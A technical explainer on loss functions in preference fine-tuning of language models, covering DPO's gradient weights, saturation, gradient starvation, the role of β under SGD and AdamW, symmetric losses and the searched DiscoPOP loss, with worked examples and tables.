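# Saturating Loss Functions and Gradient Starvation in Preference Fine-Tuning of Language Models

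## What do link function, saturation and gradient starvation mean in preference training?

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage of training a language model. Developers take a model that already follows instructions and collect comparisons in which a person (or another model) picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. They then train the model to favour the kind of response that raters pick. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) how to do this with one loss function applied directly to the comparisons. Many related methods keep DPO's structure but use a different loss.

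A loss function gives each training example a number, and training lowers the average of those numbers. The slope of the loss at an example determines how strongly that example changes the model. The loss is saturated where its slope is nearly zero, so examples there barely change the model. Researchers call this gradient starvation, though they use the term for two different things.

### From a comparison to a loss

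A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from the PRISM dataset in which the prompt is a question about who the South African president is. One model answered Jacob Zuma, and another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The rater preferred the second answer. The label records which response the rater preferred, but not by how much.

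The model in training is called the policy, πθ, where θ stands for its parameters. Next to it sits the reference model, πref, a frozen copy that is usually the checkpoint from which preference training starts. In the older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model r(x, y) to the comparisons and then look for the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ πref).

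The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the reference's, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized.

DPO gets rid of the separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution, in which the best policy is the reference reweighted by reward:

π(y | x) = πref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless, but it turns out not to matter. Solve the equation for the reward:

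r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x)/πref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons from 1952, gives the probability that y⁺ beats y⁻ as σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Z(x) cancels because the probability depends only on the difference in reward and Z(x) is the same for both responses. Lambert writes out the algebra line by line in *Lecture 6*.

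What remains depends on four log-probabilities, and a little notation keeps them in order:

- The policy margin is Δθ = log πθ(y⁺ | x) − log πθ(y⁻ | x).
- The reference margin Δref is the same difference under πref.
- The relative margin is Δ = Δθ − Δref.
- The scaled margin is z = βΔ.

The model's probability for the observed preference is then σ(βΔ). Taking minus its logarithm, as in any maximum-likelihood fit, gives the DPO loss for one pair:

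−log σ(βΔ) = log(1 + e^(−βΔ)).

When training starts from the reference model, Δ is zero for every pair. A positive Δ means that the policy gives the preferred response better odds against the rejected one than the reference does, but the rejected response may still be more probable. In discussions of these losses, a "well ranked" pair is normally one with a large positive z, so the ranking is relative to the reference.

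### What the shape of the loss controls

Nothing forces the last step to use a logarithm of σ. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, write a whole family of methods as ℓ(βΔ), where ℓ is some scalar function, and recover DPO and several rivals by choosing ℓ. The chain rule gives the gradient for any member of the family:

∇θ ℓ(βΔ) = βℓ′(z) · ∇θΔθ.

Δref has dropped out because the reference is frozen. Define the gradient weight as w = −βℓ′(z). Gradient descent then moves the parameters by the learning rate times w times

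∇θΔθ = ∇θ log πθ(y⁺ | x) − ∇θ log πθ(y⁻ | x).

For DPO the weight is w = βσ(−z).

The loss function appears only in w. The vector ∇θΔθ, the direction in parameter space that widens this pair's margin, depends on the current model and the two texts. Replacing the logistic loss with another can change the size of the pair's contribution, or reverse it if w is negative, but can't otherwise change its direction. A batch update is a weighted sum of many such vectors, so the shape of the loss does affect the direction of the overall step by determining which pairs dominate the sum.

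Rafailov and colleagues report that their method could make the language model degenerate without this scalar weight.

β enters the weight twice, once as a multiplier in front and once inside σ. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, makes this the centre of a critique: people tune β as though it only set the distance from the reference, while it also rescales every update. Under plain gradient descent a larger learning rate can make up for a smaller multiplier. The β inside σ does a different job, since it sets how large a margin has to be before the curve bends.

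### One pair in numbers

Suppose the two models assign these log-probabilities (natural logarithms, summed over the tokens of each response; the values are invented):

| | Preferred response | Rejected response | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −60 | −58 | Δref = −2 |
| Policy | −62 | −68 | Δθ = 6 |

The relative margin is Δ = 6 − (−2) = 8. At β = 0.1 the scaled margin is z = 0.8, the loss is log(1 + e^(−0.8)) ≈ 0.371, and the gradient weight is 0.1 × σ(−0.8) ≈ 0.031. Before training, the pair had Δ = 0, a loss of log 2 ≈ 0.693 and a weight of 0.05, so its weight has fallen to about 62% of its initial value.

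The preferred response's log-probability, however, fell from −60 to −62, which makes the response about a seventh as likely as it was under the reference. The margin grew only because the rejected response's log-probability fell further. A policy with log-probabilities of −57 for the preferred response and −63 for the rejected one would have the same Δ, loss and weight. Lambert warns about this, using a training run of the 1B Olmo model in which the margin widened although the preferred response's log-probability could still drift down.

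If the rejected response in the example continues to fall until it reaches −110 while the preferred one stays at −62, then Δ = 50, z = 5, and the weight is about 0.0007, roughly one seventy-fifth of its starting value. Training on this pair has nearly stopped, although the preferred response is still less likely than it was at the start. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes the same mechanism, in which strong suppression of the rejected response drives the shared coefficient towards zero and so ends the signal for both responses.

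### Three things called a link function

In statistics, a link function connects a hidden score to a probability. Kallus (2025) uses the term this way in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, for a function F that maps the reward difference to the probability that a rater prefers y⁺. F has to be a cumulative distribution function, rising from 0 to 1, because it describes noise. A rater picks the better response whenever the noise in their judgement is smaller than the true difference in reward. DPO fixes F to the logistic function σ. Kallus objects that nobody knows the true F and that a wrong choice can bias the inferred rewards, so he develops methods that leave F unspecified.

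From F one gets a loss, −log F(βΔ), and people often call the loss itself, or its shape, the link. The general weight, which Kruzhilov derives, is

w = β · F′(z)/F(z).

The assumed distribution of rater noise therefore determines how much weight each pair gets in the gradient. With Gaussian noise, the weight on a badly ranked pair keeps growing roughly in proportion to |z|, whereas with DPO's logistic noise it levels off at β. With Student-t noise, which has heavy tails, the formula gives a weight that shrinks like 1/|z|. The intuition is that if raters sometimes make wild errors, a badly ranked pair is more likely to be mislabeled, so it should have less influence on the fitted model.

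Some useful losses do not come from a link in this way. Because −log F goes to infinity as F goes to zero, a loss that is bounded above, such as σ(−z), is not the negative log-likelihood of any F.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) uses the remaining sense of "link function", which concerns a different part of the formula. Here it means the function applied to the probability ratio πθ/πref before taking the difference between the two responses. In DPO this function is the logarithm. The paper's method, χPO, replaces it with the ratio plus its logarithm, which corresponds to a stricter penalty on moving away from the reference model. This changes the direction of the pair's update as well as its length, because χPO multiplies the gradient of each response's log-probability by one plus that response's ratio, whereas in DPO both gradients are scaled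 by the same amount.

From here on, "link function" means the map F or, more loosely, the scalar loss built from it. The function applied to the ratio stays the logarithm.

### Saturation

A loss saturates in a direction if its gradient weight tends to zero as the margin z grows large in that direction. When the loss is plotted against z, badly ranked pairs are on the left and well-ranked pairs are on the right.

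DPO's curve falls in a nearly straight line from the upper left, bends around zero and flattens along the axis to the right. The weight is close to β on the far left and close to zero on the far right, a pattern called one-sided, or asymmetric, saturation. In *LSC-DPO*, Qu, Han and colleagues (2026) call σ(−z) the "learning signal" and tracked it while training Llama3-8B with fixed β on Anthropic-HH, a public set of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. The signal started high, fell and settled at a lower level, and its path depended heavily on β.

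The sigmoid loss σ(−z) falls from a high plateau to a low one as z increases. Its weight, βσ(z)σ(−z), approaches zero on both plateaus, so the saturation is two-sided. A pair that the policy gets badly wrong therefore receives as little training as one it gets thoroughly right.

A linear loss with a negative slope never saturates. Kruzhilov obtains one, −Δ/2, as the limit of a rescaled DPO loss when β goes to zero. The weight is one half whatever the margin, so the loss by itself doesn't define when a pair has been learned well enough. In Kruzhilov's experiments, this version was less stable than any with β above zero.

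A loss can have a target margin without saturating. IPO (identity preference optimisation) uses a squared loss, (Δ − 1/(2τ))², where τ sets the target margin. Its weight is zero exactly at the target and negative beyond it, so training reduces the margin of any pair that overshoots. IPO does not saturate in the sense used here, because its weight never fades in either tail.

Losses usually saturate on only one side. Of the six losses that Tang and colleagues tabulate from the older literature on classification, four (logistic, hinge, exponential and truncated quadratic) go flat only for well-ranked pairs. The squared loss goes flat on neither side. The Savage loss, 1/(1 + e^z)², goes flat on both, so it is not convex, though it appears in a table of convex losses.

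How soon a loss curve flattens depends on β. DPO's weight drops to 1% of its maximum at z ≈ 4.6, which is a relative margin of 46 at β = 0.1 and 460 at β = 0.01. These margins are summed over whole responses, so for 200-token responses, a margin of 46 is only 0.23 units of log-probability per token, which training could plausibly reach.

### Starvation of pairs and starvation of features

Gradient starvation occurs when a pair's own gradient weight is too small for the model to learn from that pair, because the pair's z lies on a flat part of the loss curve. A small β does not count as starvation, because it shrinks the weights of all pairs together.

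*Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* (2025) uses the term in this sense for an extreme case. Its loss subtracts a threshold δ from DPO's −log σ(z) and replaces negative results with zero, so a pair gets no gradient once its DPO loss falls below δ. With δ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, for example, pairs would drop out at a relative margin of about 4.3. The worked pair above, with Δ = 8, would get no gradient, whereas DPO still gives it 62% of its initial weight. The method did worse than DPO, and the paper's explanation is that small models need the easy pairs to learn basic syntax and style before they can use the hard ones. That is plausible, but the lower scores alone do not establish it, because a loss can do worse than DPO for other reasons.

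"Gradient starvation" originally referred to features. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term for classifiers in which frequent features deprive rarer ones of gradient. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes the general mechanism. Once a network classifies examples correctly using a feature it learned quickly, those examples contribute little gradient, so the network doesn't learn their other features.

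In preference training, gradient starvation might occur when the preferred responses in a dataset tend to be both longer and more accurate, and length is easier to learn. As the policy starts to favour long responses, Δ would rise on most pairs and their weights would fall. The policy could have learned accuracy from those same pairs, but by then they would contribute little gradient for learning any feature.

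The two kinds of starvation call for different checks. Logging the gradient weight of every pair will find starved pairs but not starved features, because pairs that contain a starved feature have large margins and low losses, just like pairs the model has learned properly. Finding a starved feature requires testing the model on pairs where the easy feature is missing or favors the worse answer, for instance where the shorter answer is the accurate one. Restoring the gradient weight may not help, since the easy feature is still there and may take up the extra gradient as well.

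## How strong is the gradient when the policy still equals the reference?

While the policy equals the reference model, Δθ equals Δref, so Δ and z are zero for every pair, whatever β is. The gradient weight −βℓ′(z) depends on the pair only through z, so every pair has the same weight, −βℓ′(0), in the first update.

The reference model's ranking of the two responses does not affect a pair's initial weight in the gradient. Suppose the reference assigns the preferred response a log-probability 30 units higher than the rejected response on one pair, and 30 units lower on another. Both pairs start at Δ = 0 and get the same weight, although the model already ranks the first pair correctly and the second incorrectly by a wide margin.

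The pairs have equal weights, but their gradients still differ because the vectors ∇θΔθ differ from pair to pair. In the first batch, the common weight factors out of the sum and leaves the average of these vectors, which does not depend on the loss function. The first gradients of any two losses with a negative slope at zero therefore point in the same direction and differ only in length. The shape of the loss starts to matter once the margins have spread out.

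At this stage, a small gradient norm in the training log also doesn't necessarily mean that each pair's gradient is small. Kruzhilov notes that the norm of the first batch gradient is β/2 times the norm of the averaged vector, so large gradients from pairs that pull in opposite directions can cancel.

### The starting weight of six losses

The starting weights follow from differentiating each loss once and setting z to zero.

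- The logistic loss log(1 + e^(−z)) has slope −σ(−z), which gives β/2.
- The sigmoid loss σ(−z) has slope −σ(z)σ(−z). Both factors are one half at zero, which gives β/4.
- The hinge loss max(0, 1 − z) has slope −1 everywhere to the left of z = 1, which gives β.
- The exponential loss e^(−z) has slope −e^(−z), which also gives β.
- The probit loss −log Φ(z) comes from Gaussian rater noise, where Φ is the normal distribution function and φ its density. Its slope is −φ(z)/Φ(z), which gives β√(2/π), or about 0.80β.
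- IPO's loss (Δ − 1/(2τ))² has no β. Its weight is 1/τ − 2Δ, which gives 1/τ.

The table gives the gradients of the same losses as the margin moves away from zero. The first five rows are in units of β. For IPO, z = 2τΔ, so the target margin is at z = 1, and the unit is 1/τ.

| Loss | Weight | z = −4 | z = −1 | z = 0 | z = 1 | z = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | σ(−z) | 0.982 | 0.731 | 0.500 | 0.269 | 0.018 |
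| Sigmoid | σ(z)σ(−z) | 0.018 | 0.197 | 0.250 | 0.197 | 0.018 |
| Hinge | 1 if z < 1, else 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | kink | 0 |
| Exponential | e^(−z) | 54.6 | 2.72 | 1 | 0.368 | 0.018 |
| Probit | φ(z)/Φ(z) | 4.23 | 1.53 | 0.798 | 0.288 | 0.0001 |
| IPO | 1 − z | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −3 |

None of these losses is saturated when the policy equals the reference, where every pair has a margin of zero. The logistic loss starts at half its maximum gradient weight. The sigmoid loss flattens on both sides but is steepest at zero, so its gradient can become small only after training has moved some pairs' margins far from zero.

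The sigmoid's gradient is weaker than the hinge's by a constant factor of four (β/4 versus β), but under plain gradient descent, quadrupling the learning rate removes this difference. The differences along a row of the table matter more, because no learning rate can change how much weight one pair gets relative to another.

Some variants give pairs unequal weights from the first step. *SP^2DPO* (2026) assigns each pair its own β based on an analysis of its content, on the grounds that a critical safety violation and a minor stylistic preference should not count as equally informative. Under a logistic loss, each pair therefore starts with a weight of half its β. GAPO, one of the methods Kruzhilov tabulates, labels each pair with the probability p that the preferred response is better and multiplies the margin by 2p − 1. A pair with p = 0.6 starts with a weight of 0.1β, a fifth of the weight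 of a pair with p = 1.

### β can stall every pair at once

For all the losses above except IPO, the starting weight is proportional to β. A very small β therefore weakens the first updates for the whole dataset and can stall a run at the reference even if no part of the loss is flat.

Kruzhilov measured the effect by training Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on HelpSteer3, a public dataset of human preferences, using stochastic gradient descent at a fixed learning rate. The initial gradient divided by β stayed constant to within about 2% across a twentyfold range of β. For example, the mean absolute gradient per parameter was 4.12 × 10⁻⁶ at β = 0.0005 and 1.64 × 10⁻⁵ at β = 0.002. The chain rule guarantees this result, so the measurement mostly confirms that the code implements the algebra correctly.

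Kruzhilov's model of this is simple. Assume that training on a pair effectively stops once its weight falls below some tolerance κ, which lumps together gradient noise, the decay of the learning rate and the limited number of steps. Setting DPO's weight equal to κ,

βσ(−βΔ) = κ,

and solving for the margin gives

Δ* = (1/β) log(β/κ − 1).

The formula gives a positive margin only if β is greater than 2κ. Below that, the starting weight β/2 is already under the tolerance, and the model predicts that the policy never leaves the reference. Kruzhilov calls this region the dead zone. As β increases past 2κ, Δ* rises to a peak and then falls. With v = β/κ − 1, setting the derivative to zero gives log v = 1 + 1/v, which has the solution v ≈ 3.59. The peak is therefore at β ≈ 4.6κ, where the margin is about 0.28/κ. Beyond the peak, a larger β makes the loss flatten at a smaller margin, and the policy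 stays closer to the reference.

The table below shows the rough shape of the HelpSteer3 sweep. The first three columns are Kruzhilov's measurements on held-out pairs, with KL divergence given per token. The last column, calculated from them, is DPO's weight at the mean margin as a share of its starting value.

| β | KL from the reference | Mean Δ | Weight left at that margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.04 | 16 | 100% |
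| 0.001 | 0.35 | 28 | 99% |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 | 81% |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 75 | 64% |
| 0.04 | 0.13 | 29 | 47% |
| 0.2 (one seed) | 0.02 | 15 | 10% |

The policies at the two ends of the table moved about the same small distance, for opposite reasons. At β = 0.2, the average pair had lost nine tenths of its starting weight, which is ordinary saturation. At β = 0.0005, the average pair still had nearly all of its starting weight, but that weight was tiny and the run ended before the policy had moved far.

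This sweep also reconciles two conflicting descriptions of β. β is usually interpreted as the strength of the KL penalty, so lowering it should let the policy move further from the reference. *SP^2DPO* describes the opposite, with smaller values giving softer updates and keeping the policy closer to the reference. At a fixed learning rate, the usual description fits values of β above the peak, and the one in *SP^2DPO* fits values below it.

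"Dead zone" is too strong a name, though, because the weight inside the zone doesn't vanish. The fitted tolerance is about 0.0006, which puts the edge of the zone near β = 0.0012. The run at β = 0.001 lies inside it and still moved further from the reference than the run at β = 0.04. A longer run or a higher learning rate should move the policy further. In Kruzhilov's derivation, κ is inversely proportional to the learning rate, so the edge and the peak depend on the training schedule as much as on the loss. Kruzhilov's two estimates of κ, 0.00060 and 0.00064, agree well, but both come from this same sweep. All the runs trained small adapter matrices (LoRA) rather than the full model.

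### Why most developers never notice

Many runs use AdamW, a standard optimiser for language models, which divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of that parameter's gradient. A factor common to all gradients then cancels. Kruzhilov writes the step as

η · m / (√v + s/β),

where η is the learning rate, m and v are running averages of the gradient and of its square with β taken out, and s is a small constant that prevents division by zero (10⁻⁸ by default in PyTorch). As long as s/β is much smaller than √v, β has dropped out of the step size. When β is small enough for s/β to dominate, the step becomes proportional to β again, just as under SGD.

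For Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback, another public preference dataset, Kruzhilov estimates that AdamW's step at the start of training falls to 90% of its compensated size at β ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁶ and to half at about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷. In runs with β at or below 10⁻⁶, the training loss stayed near log 2 and the policy barely moved from the reference, while a run at 10⁻³ clearly learned. Typical values of β lie between 0.01 and 0.2, thousands of times above the threshold, so the stall at small β mainly affects people who train with SGD or try extreme settings. A larger s or aggressive gradient clipping would raise the threshold.

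The constants in the table of weights cancel in the same way. With AdamW, the first steps are practically the same size for a sigmoid loss, whose weight starts at β/4, as for a logistic loss, whose weight starts at β/2.

Even with AdamW, the loss alone does not show how far the policy has moved from the reference, so it is a poor guide for choosing β. DPO's loss is log 2 at the reference for every β, and afterwards it depends only on the product βΔ, so halving β and doubling Δ leaves it unchanged. Kruzhilov trained two sets of models on UltraFeedback using SGD, one with β = 0.01 and the other with β = 0.02 and half the learning rate. After the first epoch, their validation losses never differed by more than about 0.005, yet the β = 0.01 policies were roughly three times as far from the reference in KL divergence. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a judge model compares responses, they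 won 49% of comparisons after a correction for length, against 62% for the β = 0.02 policies.

Kruzhilov's remedy is to divide the loss by β and shift it so that it is zero at the reference:

(1/β) log[(1 + e^(−βΔ))/2].

This loss, the centred softplus, has the same minimiser as DPO, but its weight is σ(−βΔ), which starts at one half for every β. Under the stopping model, the final margin becomes (1/β) log[(1 − κ)/κ], which rises steadily as β falls, without a dead zone or a peak. β now sets only where the curve bends, while the size of the step depends on the learning rate.

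The new loss makes tuning easier because changing β no longer also changes the learning speed. Kruzhilov does not claim that it trains better models. With SGD, multiplying its learning rate by β makes its updates identical to DPO's, and in eight matched pairs of HelpSteer3 runs, no benchmark score differed significantly.

### A target away from zero

An offset can leave the first updates with too little gradient even when β is sensible. Some methods require more than a positive margin, so they subtract a constant c from z inside the loss, which moves the bend in the curve to around z = c. The policy still starts at z = 0, which is now c units to the left of the bend.

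SimPO, a variant of DPO with no reference model, includes a target margin γ in its loss, −log σ(βm − γ), where m is the policy's own margin per token. *ξ-DPO* (2026) derives the gradient weight as β[1 − σ(βm − γ)]. At m = 0 this equals βσ(γ), so a positive target raises the weight there.

With a logistic loss, then, a positive offset is harmless to the early signal. With the sigmoid loss it isn't:

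| Offset c | Logistic weight at the reference | Sigmoid weight at the reference |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.0067β | 0.0066β |
| 0 | 0.500β | 0.250β |
| 2 | 0.881β | 0.105β |
| 5 | 0.993β | 0.0066β |

With a target of z = 5, the sigmoid loss starts on its upper plateau, where its gradient weight is about 1/38 of its value at z = 0. The logistic loss has nearly its full weight there because it never flattens on that side. With a target of −5, both losses start on their lower plateaus and both gradients are small, because every pair already counts as well ranked.

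If a single pair's vector ∇θΔθ keeps a constant length and the steps are small, the number of steps needed to move the pair under the sigmoid loss is proportional to the integral of 1/[σ(z − c)σ(c − z)] over the range of z covered. Moving the pair from z = 0 to z = 1 takes about 22 times as many steps with c = 5 as with no offset. With the logistic loss, the same offset reduces the number of steps by a factor of about 2.7.

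AdamW can partly compensate when a run starts on the plateau, because every pair's weight is small by the same factor. It can't correct the differences in relative weight that then develop between pairs. On the upper plateau, a pair that has reached z = 1 gets about 2.7 times the weight of a pair still at z = 0, so the pairs that happen to move first pull further ahead.

Leaving out the reference model has a similar effect, but with a different offset for each pair. The policy margin satisfies βΔθ = z + βΔref, so a loss computed on βΔθ is a loss in z with c = −βΔref. At β = 0.1, if the starting model favours the rejected response by 50 units of log-probability, the pair has c = 5. A reference-free sigmoid loss would hardly train on this pair, while the logistic loss would give it nearly maximal weight. Subtracting the reference margin starts every pair at the centre of the curve.

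### The pull back towards the reference

The weight at zero determines the first step. The second derivative determines what happens just after it. Tang and colleagues expand the average loss around Δ = 0:

E[ℓ(βΔ)] ≈ ℓ(0) + ℓ′(0)β · E[Δ] + ½ℓ″(0)β² · E[Δ²].

Since ℓ′(0) is negative, lowering the linear term widens the margins, which is how the policy learns the preferences. When ℓ″(0) is positive, the squared term is smallest when every Δ is zero, so it pulls the policy back towards the reference. When the policy is close to the reference, every smooth loss of this kind behaves like IPO's squared loss.

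The ratio |ℓ″(0)/ℓ′(0)|, multiplied by β, measures the pull toward the reference relative to the push away from it. The ratio is 1 for the squared and exponential losses, about 0.80 for the probit loss and 0.5 for the logistic loss. Close to the reference, DPO, which uses the logistic loss, therefore needs about twice the β of a squared loss for the same restraint. Tang and colleagues' tuning experiments agree with the direction of this difference. The expansion fails for the hinge loss, which is linear at zero and has curvature only at its corner, z = 1.

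The approximation becomes less accurate as z grows from zero. For the logistic loss, it replaces the weight σ(−z) with 1/2 − z/4. At z = 1 this gives 0.25, close to the true value of 0.27, but at z = 2 it gives zero, while the true value is 0.12. Beyond z = 2 the approximate weight is negative, which would mean that training pushes the margin back down. DPO's actual weight is always positive, so training keeps pushing the margin up, though less strongly as the margin grows.

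There is an exact version of the same split. Because log σ(z) − log σ(−z) = z, one can write

−log σ(z) = −z/2 − ½[log σ(z) + log σ(−z)].

The bracketed part stays the same when z changes sign, and the whole second term has its minimum at z = 0. The logistic loss is therefore a linear preference term plus an even penalty at every margin. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) pairs log σ(z) with log σ(−z) in this way to rewrite the gradient of DPO's loss averaged over all possible pairs.

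The penalty also protects less than it may appear to, because it is measured only on the pairs in the dataset, whereas the KL divergence in the original objective is measured on responses the policy generates. Tang and colleagues show that the gradient of the KL divergence has the same squared form, but with responses drawn from the current policy. In their toy example with mixtures of three Gaussians, the squared penalty had low points far from the reference, where the KL divergence was not small.

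### Symmetric losses have no such pull

Tang and colleagues work with convex losses. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) considers non-convex losses as a defence against wrong labels, specifically those for which ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is constant. It includes in this class the sigmoid-based loss of ROPO, an earlier method for noisy preferences. The plain sigmoid loss also belongs to the class, since σ(−z) + σ(z) = 1.

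What the expansion implies for such losses takes only a short derivation. Start from

ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) = C.

Differentiating the symmetry condition once gives ℓ′(z) = ℓ′(−z), so the gradient weight is the same at z and −z. Differentiating again gives ℓ″(z) = −ℓ″(−z). Setting z = 0 gives ℓ″(0) = −ℓ″(0), so ℓ″(0) = 0. The squared term therefore disappears for every smooth symmetric loss and any β.

Splitting the loss exactly into an even part, ½[ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z)], and an odd part gives the same result. For a symmetric loss, the even part is the constant C/2, so it has no gradient at any margin. Symmetric losses also can't be convex unless they are straight lines, because convexity requires ℓ″ to be non-negative at both z and −z, while symmetry makes ℓ″(−z) = −ℓ″(z).

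The difference shows up early in training. Under the logistic loss, a pair's weight falls to 76% of its starting value at z = 0.5 and rises to 124% at z = −0.5, so pairs that fall behind count for more. Under the sigmoid loss, the weight is 94% of its starting value at both points. Close to the reference, the sigmoid loss therefore behaves almost like the linear loss −z/4, and β acts much like a learning rate. Only the flat tails, an added penalty or stopping training can limit how far the policy moves from the reference.

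### DiscoPOP, a loss with the wrong slope at zero

Tang and colleagues require ℓ′(0) to be negative, so that the first step widens the margins. All six losses in the table satisfy this. One loss, which was not designed by people, violates the requirement but has good published results.

Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 write candidate loss functions as code. Each candidate that passed some basic tests (whether the output had the right shape, for instance) went on to fine-tune a seven-billion-parameter Gemma model. The researchers scored the result on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions with GPT-4 as judge, and reported the score back to GPT-4 before asking for the next proposal. After about 100 candidates they singled out one that they named DiscoPOP:

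ℓ(z) = [1 − σ(z/T)] · log(1 + e^(−z)) + σ(z/T) · e^(−z), with T = 0.05.

It is a blend that switches from the logistic loss on the left to the exponential loss on the right. With T so small the switch is abrupt and is almost complete by z = ±0.25. The exponential loss is higher than the logistic loss at zero (1 against log 2 ≈ 0.693), so the blend has to climb from one curve to the other. The derivative at zero is

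ℓ′(0) = (1 − log 2)/(4T) − ¼ − ½ ≈ 1.534 − 0.75 ≈ 0.78.

At z = 0, the slope of the loss is positive and the gradient weight is −0.78β. The first update therefore narrows the margins, moving the policy towards the rejected responses. The weight is positive at both z = −0.25 (0.51β) and z = 0.25 (0.75β).

Solving ℓ′(z) = 0 numerically gives a local minimum of the loss at z ≈ −0.12 and a local maximum at z ≈ 0.07, with the gradient reversed between them. At β = 0.05, the value used in the search, this interval corresponds to relative margins Δ between −2.4 and 1.4. A pair trained by itself in very small steps would move to Δ ≈ −2.4 and stay there. In a real run, updates from other pairs also move each margin, and training can produce margins of tens or more. Most pairs could therefore plausibly be carried across an interval only a few units wide.

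The failures that Lu and colleagues report fit this account. When they trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, DiscoPOP had trouble converging at β of 0.01 or below. At 0.01 the model got stuck writing mostly negative reviews, and they suspected it was caught in the local minimum on the left. At that β the reversed stretch covers relative margins from about −12 to 7, five times as wide a range as at 0.05. At β of 2.5 and above, the loss spiked and training collapsed, which they attributed to large gradients in the non-convex part.

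Lu and colleagues suggest that the reversal might help by introducing a curriculum or some useful randomness, but they ran no experiment that isolates its effect. Their other candidate losses allow an indirect check. CELL mixes the same logistic and exponential losses in fixed equal shares. PADLL multiplies the logistic loss by 0.9, then halves it for pairs with a negative margin. The starting weights below are calculated from the published formulas, and the AlpacaEval 2 win rates are against GPT-4.

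| Loss | Weight at the reference | MT-Bench (out of 10) | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.50β | 7.89 | 11.2% ± 1.0 | 12.8% ± 0.7 |
| CELL | 0.75β | 7.93 | 10.3% ± 0.9 | 12.3% ± 0.6 |
| PADLL | 0.45β | 7.94 | 14.1% ± 1.0 | 14.9% ± 0.7 |
| DiscoPOP | −0.78β | 7.92 | 13.2% ± 1.0 | 14.8% ± 0.7 |

DiscoPOP beat CELL on AlpacaEval, so mixing the two losses is not enough to explain its score. But PADLL did just as well with an ordinary starting weight, so a reversed slope is not necessary for that score. The margin over DPO is uncertain. A publicly released DPO model built on the same base scored 14.7% on the length-controlled measure, level with DiscoPOP. On summarising Reddit posts, DiscoPOP's summaries beat the human-preferred ones 87.6% of the time, and DPO's did so 88.3% of the time. In the film-review test, DiscoPOP did earn more reward than DPO at a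 lower KL divergence when β was between 0.025 and 0.1. The safest conclusion is that briefly reversing the slope at the start of training did little harm at the β for which the search selected this loss.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), which analyses why the probability of preferred responses can fall during DPO, assumes a loss that is convex and decreasing around the starting margin. This assumption excludes DiscoPOP, which is increasing there, and the sigmoid loss, which is decreasing but not convex just below zero.

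Later searches have done more to change the search procedure than to explain this loss. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) tunes a parametrised objective on simulated robot-control tasks and transfers it to language models, and it describes the approach as complementary to DiscoPOP's. *AutoPref* (2026) applies a similar language-model-driven search to combinatorial optimisation problems, and it screens each candidate's behaviour as well as training it. For a preference loss, checking the sign of the derivative at z = 0 is a useful screen that takes almost no compute.

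## What happens when a loss flattens only for well-ranked pairs?

Under DPO's logistic loss, a pair that starts at the reference loses weight as its margin widens, falling to 1% of the maximum at z ≈ 4.6. Beyond about z = 3, the weight, σ(−z), is close to e^(−z), so it falls about tenfold each time z rises by another 2.3.

As z falls, the weight levels off at β, so DPO can at most double a pair's starting weight, but it can shrink that weight toward zero. A pair at z = −4.6 counts 99 times as much as a pair at z = 4.6.

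### The slope of σ and the slope of −log σ

DPO's gradient does not vanish for badly ranked pairs, although some papers say it does. Wang (2026), in *Group Orthogonalized Policy Optimization* (GOPO), gives its magnitude as βσ(m)(1 − σ(m)), where m is the margin, and concludes that it never exceeds β/4 and decays exponentially as m grows in either direction. That expression is β times the slope of σ. But the same paper writes DPO's loss as −log σ(βm), and the logarithm changes the slope:

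d/dz [−log σ(z)] = −σ′(z)/σ(z) = −σ(z)σ(−z)/σ(z) = −σ(−z).

Dividing by σ(z) cancels the factor that goes to zero as z becomes very negative. Numerically, the loss falls from 5.0067 at z = −5 to 4.9074 at z = −4.9, so its slope there is about −0.993. With β = 1, Wang's formula gives a magnitude of 0.0066 at z = −5, about 150 times too small.

The second derivative, σ(z)σ(−z), does approach zero on both sides. When z is very negative, the loss is nearly a straight line, so it has almost no curvature but nearly its full slope. Wang's formula would be right for the sigmoid loss σ(−z). The error does not affect the paper's experiments, which compare GOPO with four reinforcement-learning methods and do not include DPO.

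### Slopes in probability and in log-probability

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-PROPERTIES*, describe a different imbalance in DPO, between the two responses of one pair. They differentiate the loss with respect to the probabilities of the responses. Write π⁺ and π⁻ for the policy's probabilities of the preferred and the rejected response, and w for the gradient weight βσ(−z). Then

∂ℓ/∂π⁺ = −w/π⁺ and ∂ℓ/∂π⁻ = w/π⁻.

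As the rejected response's probability π⁻ goes to zero, w shrinks in proportion to (π⁻)^β. The loss's derivative with respect to the preferred response's probability therefore vanishes, while its derivative with respect to π⁻ grows without limit in magnitude if β is below 1. Yan and colleagues conclude that DPO gradually stops making the preferred response more likely and only makes the rejected one less likely.

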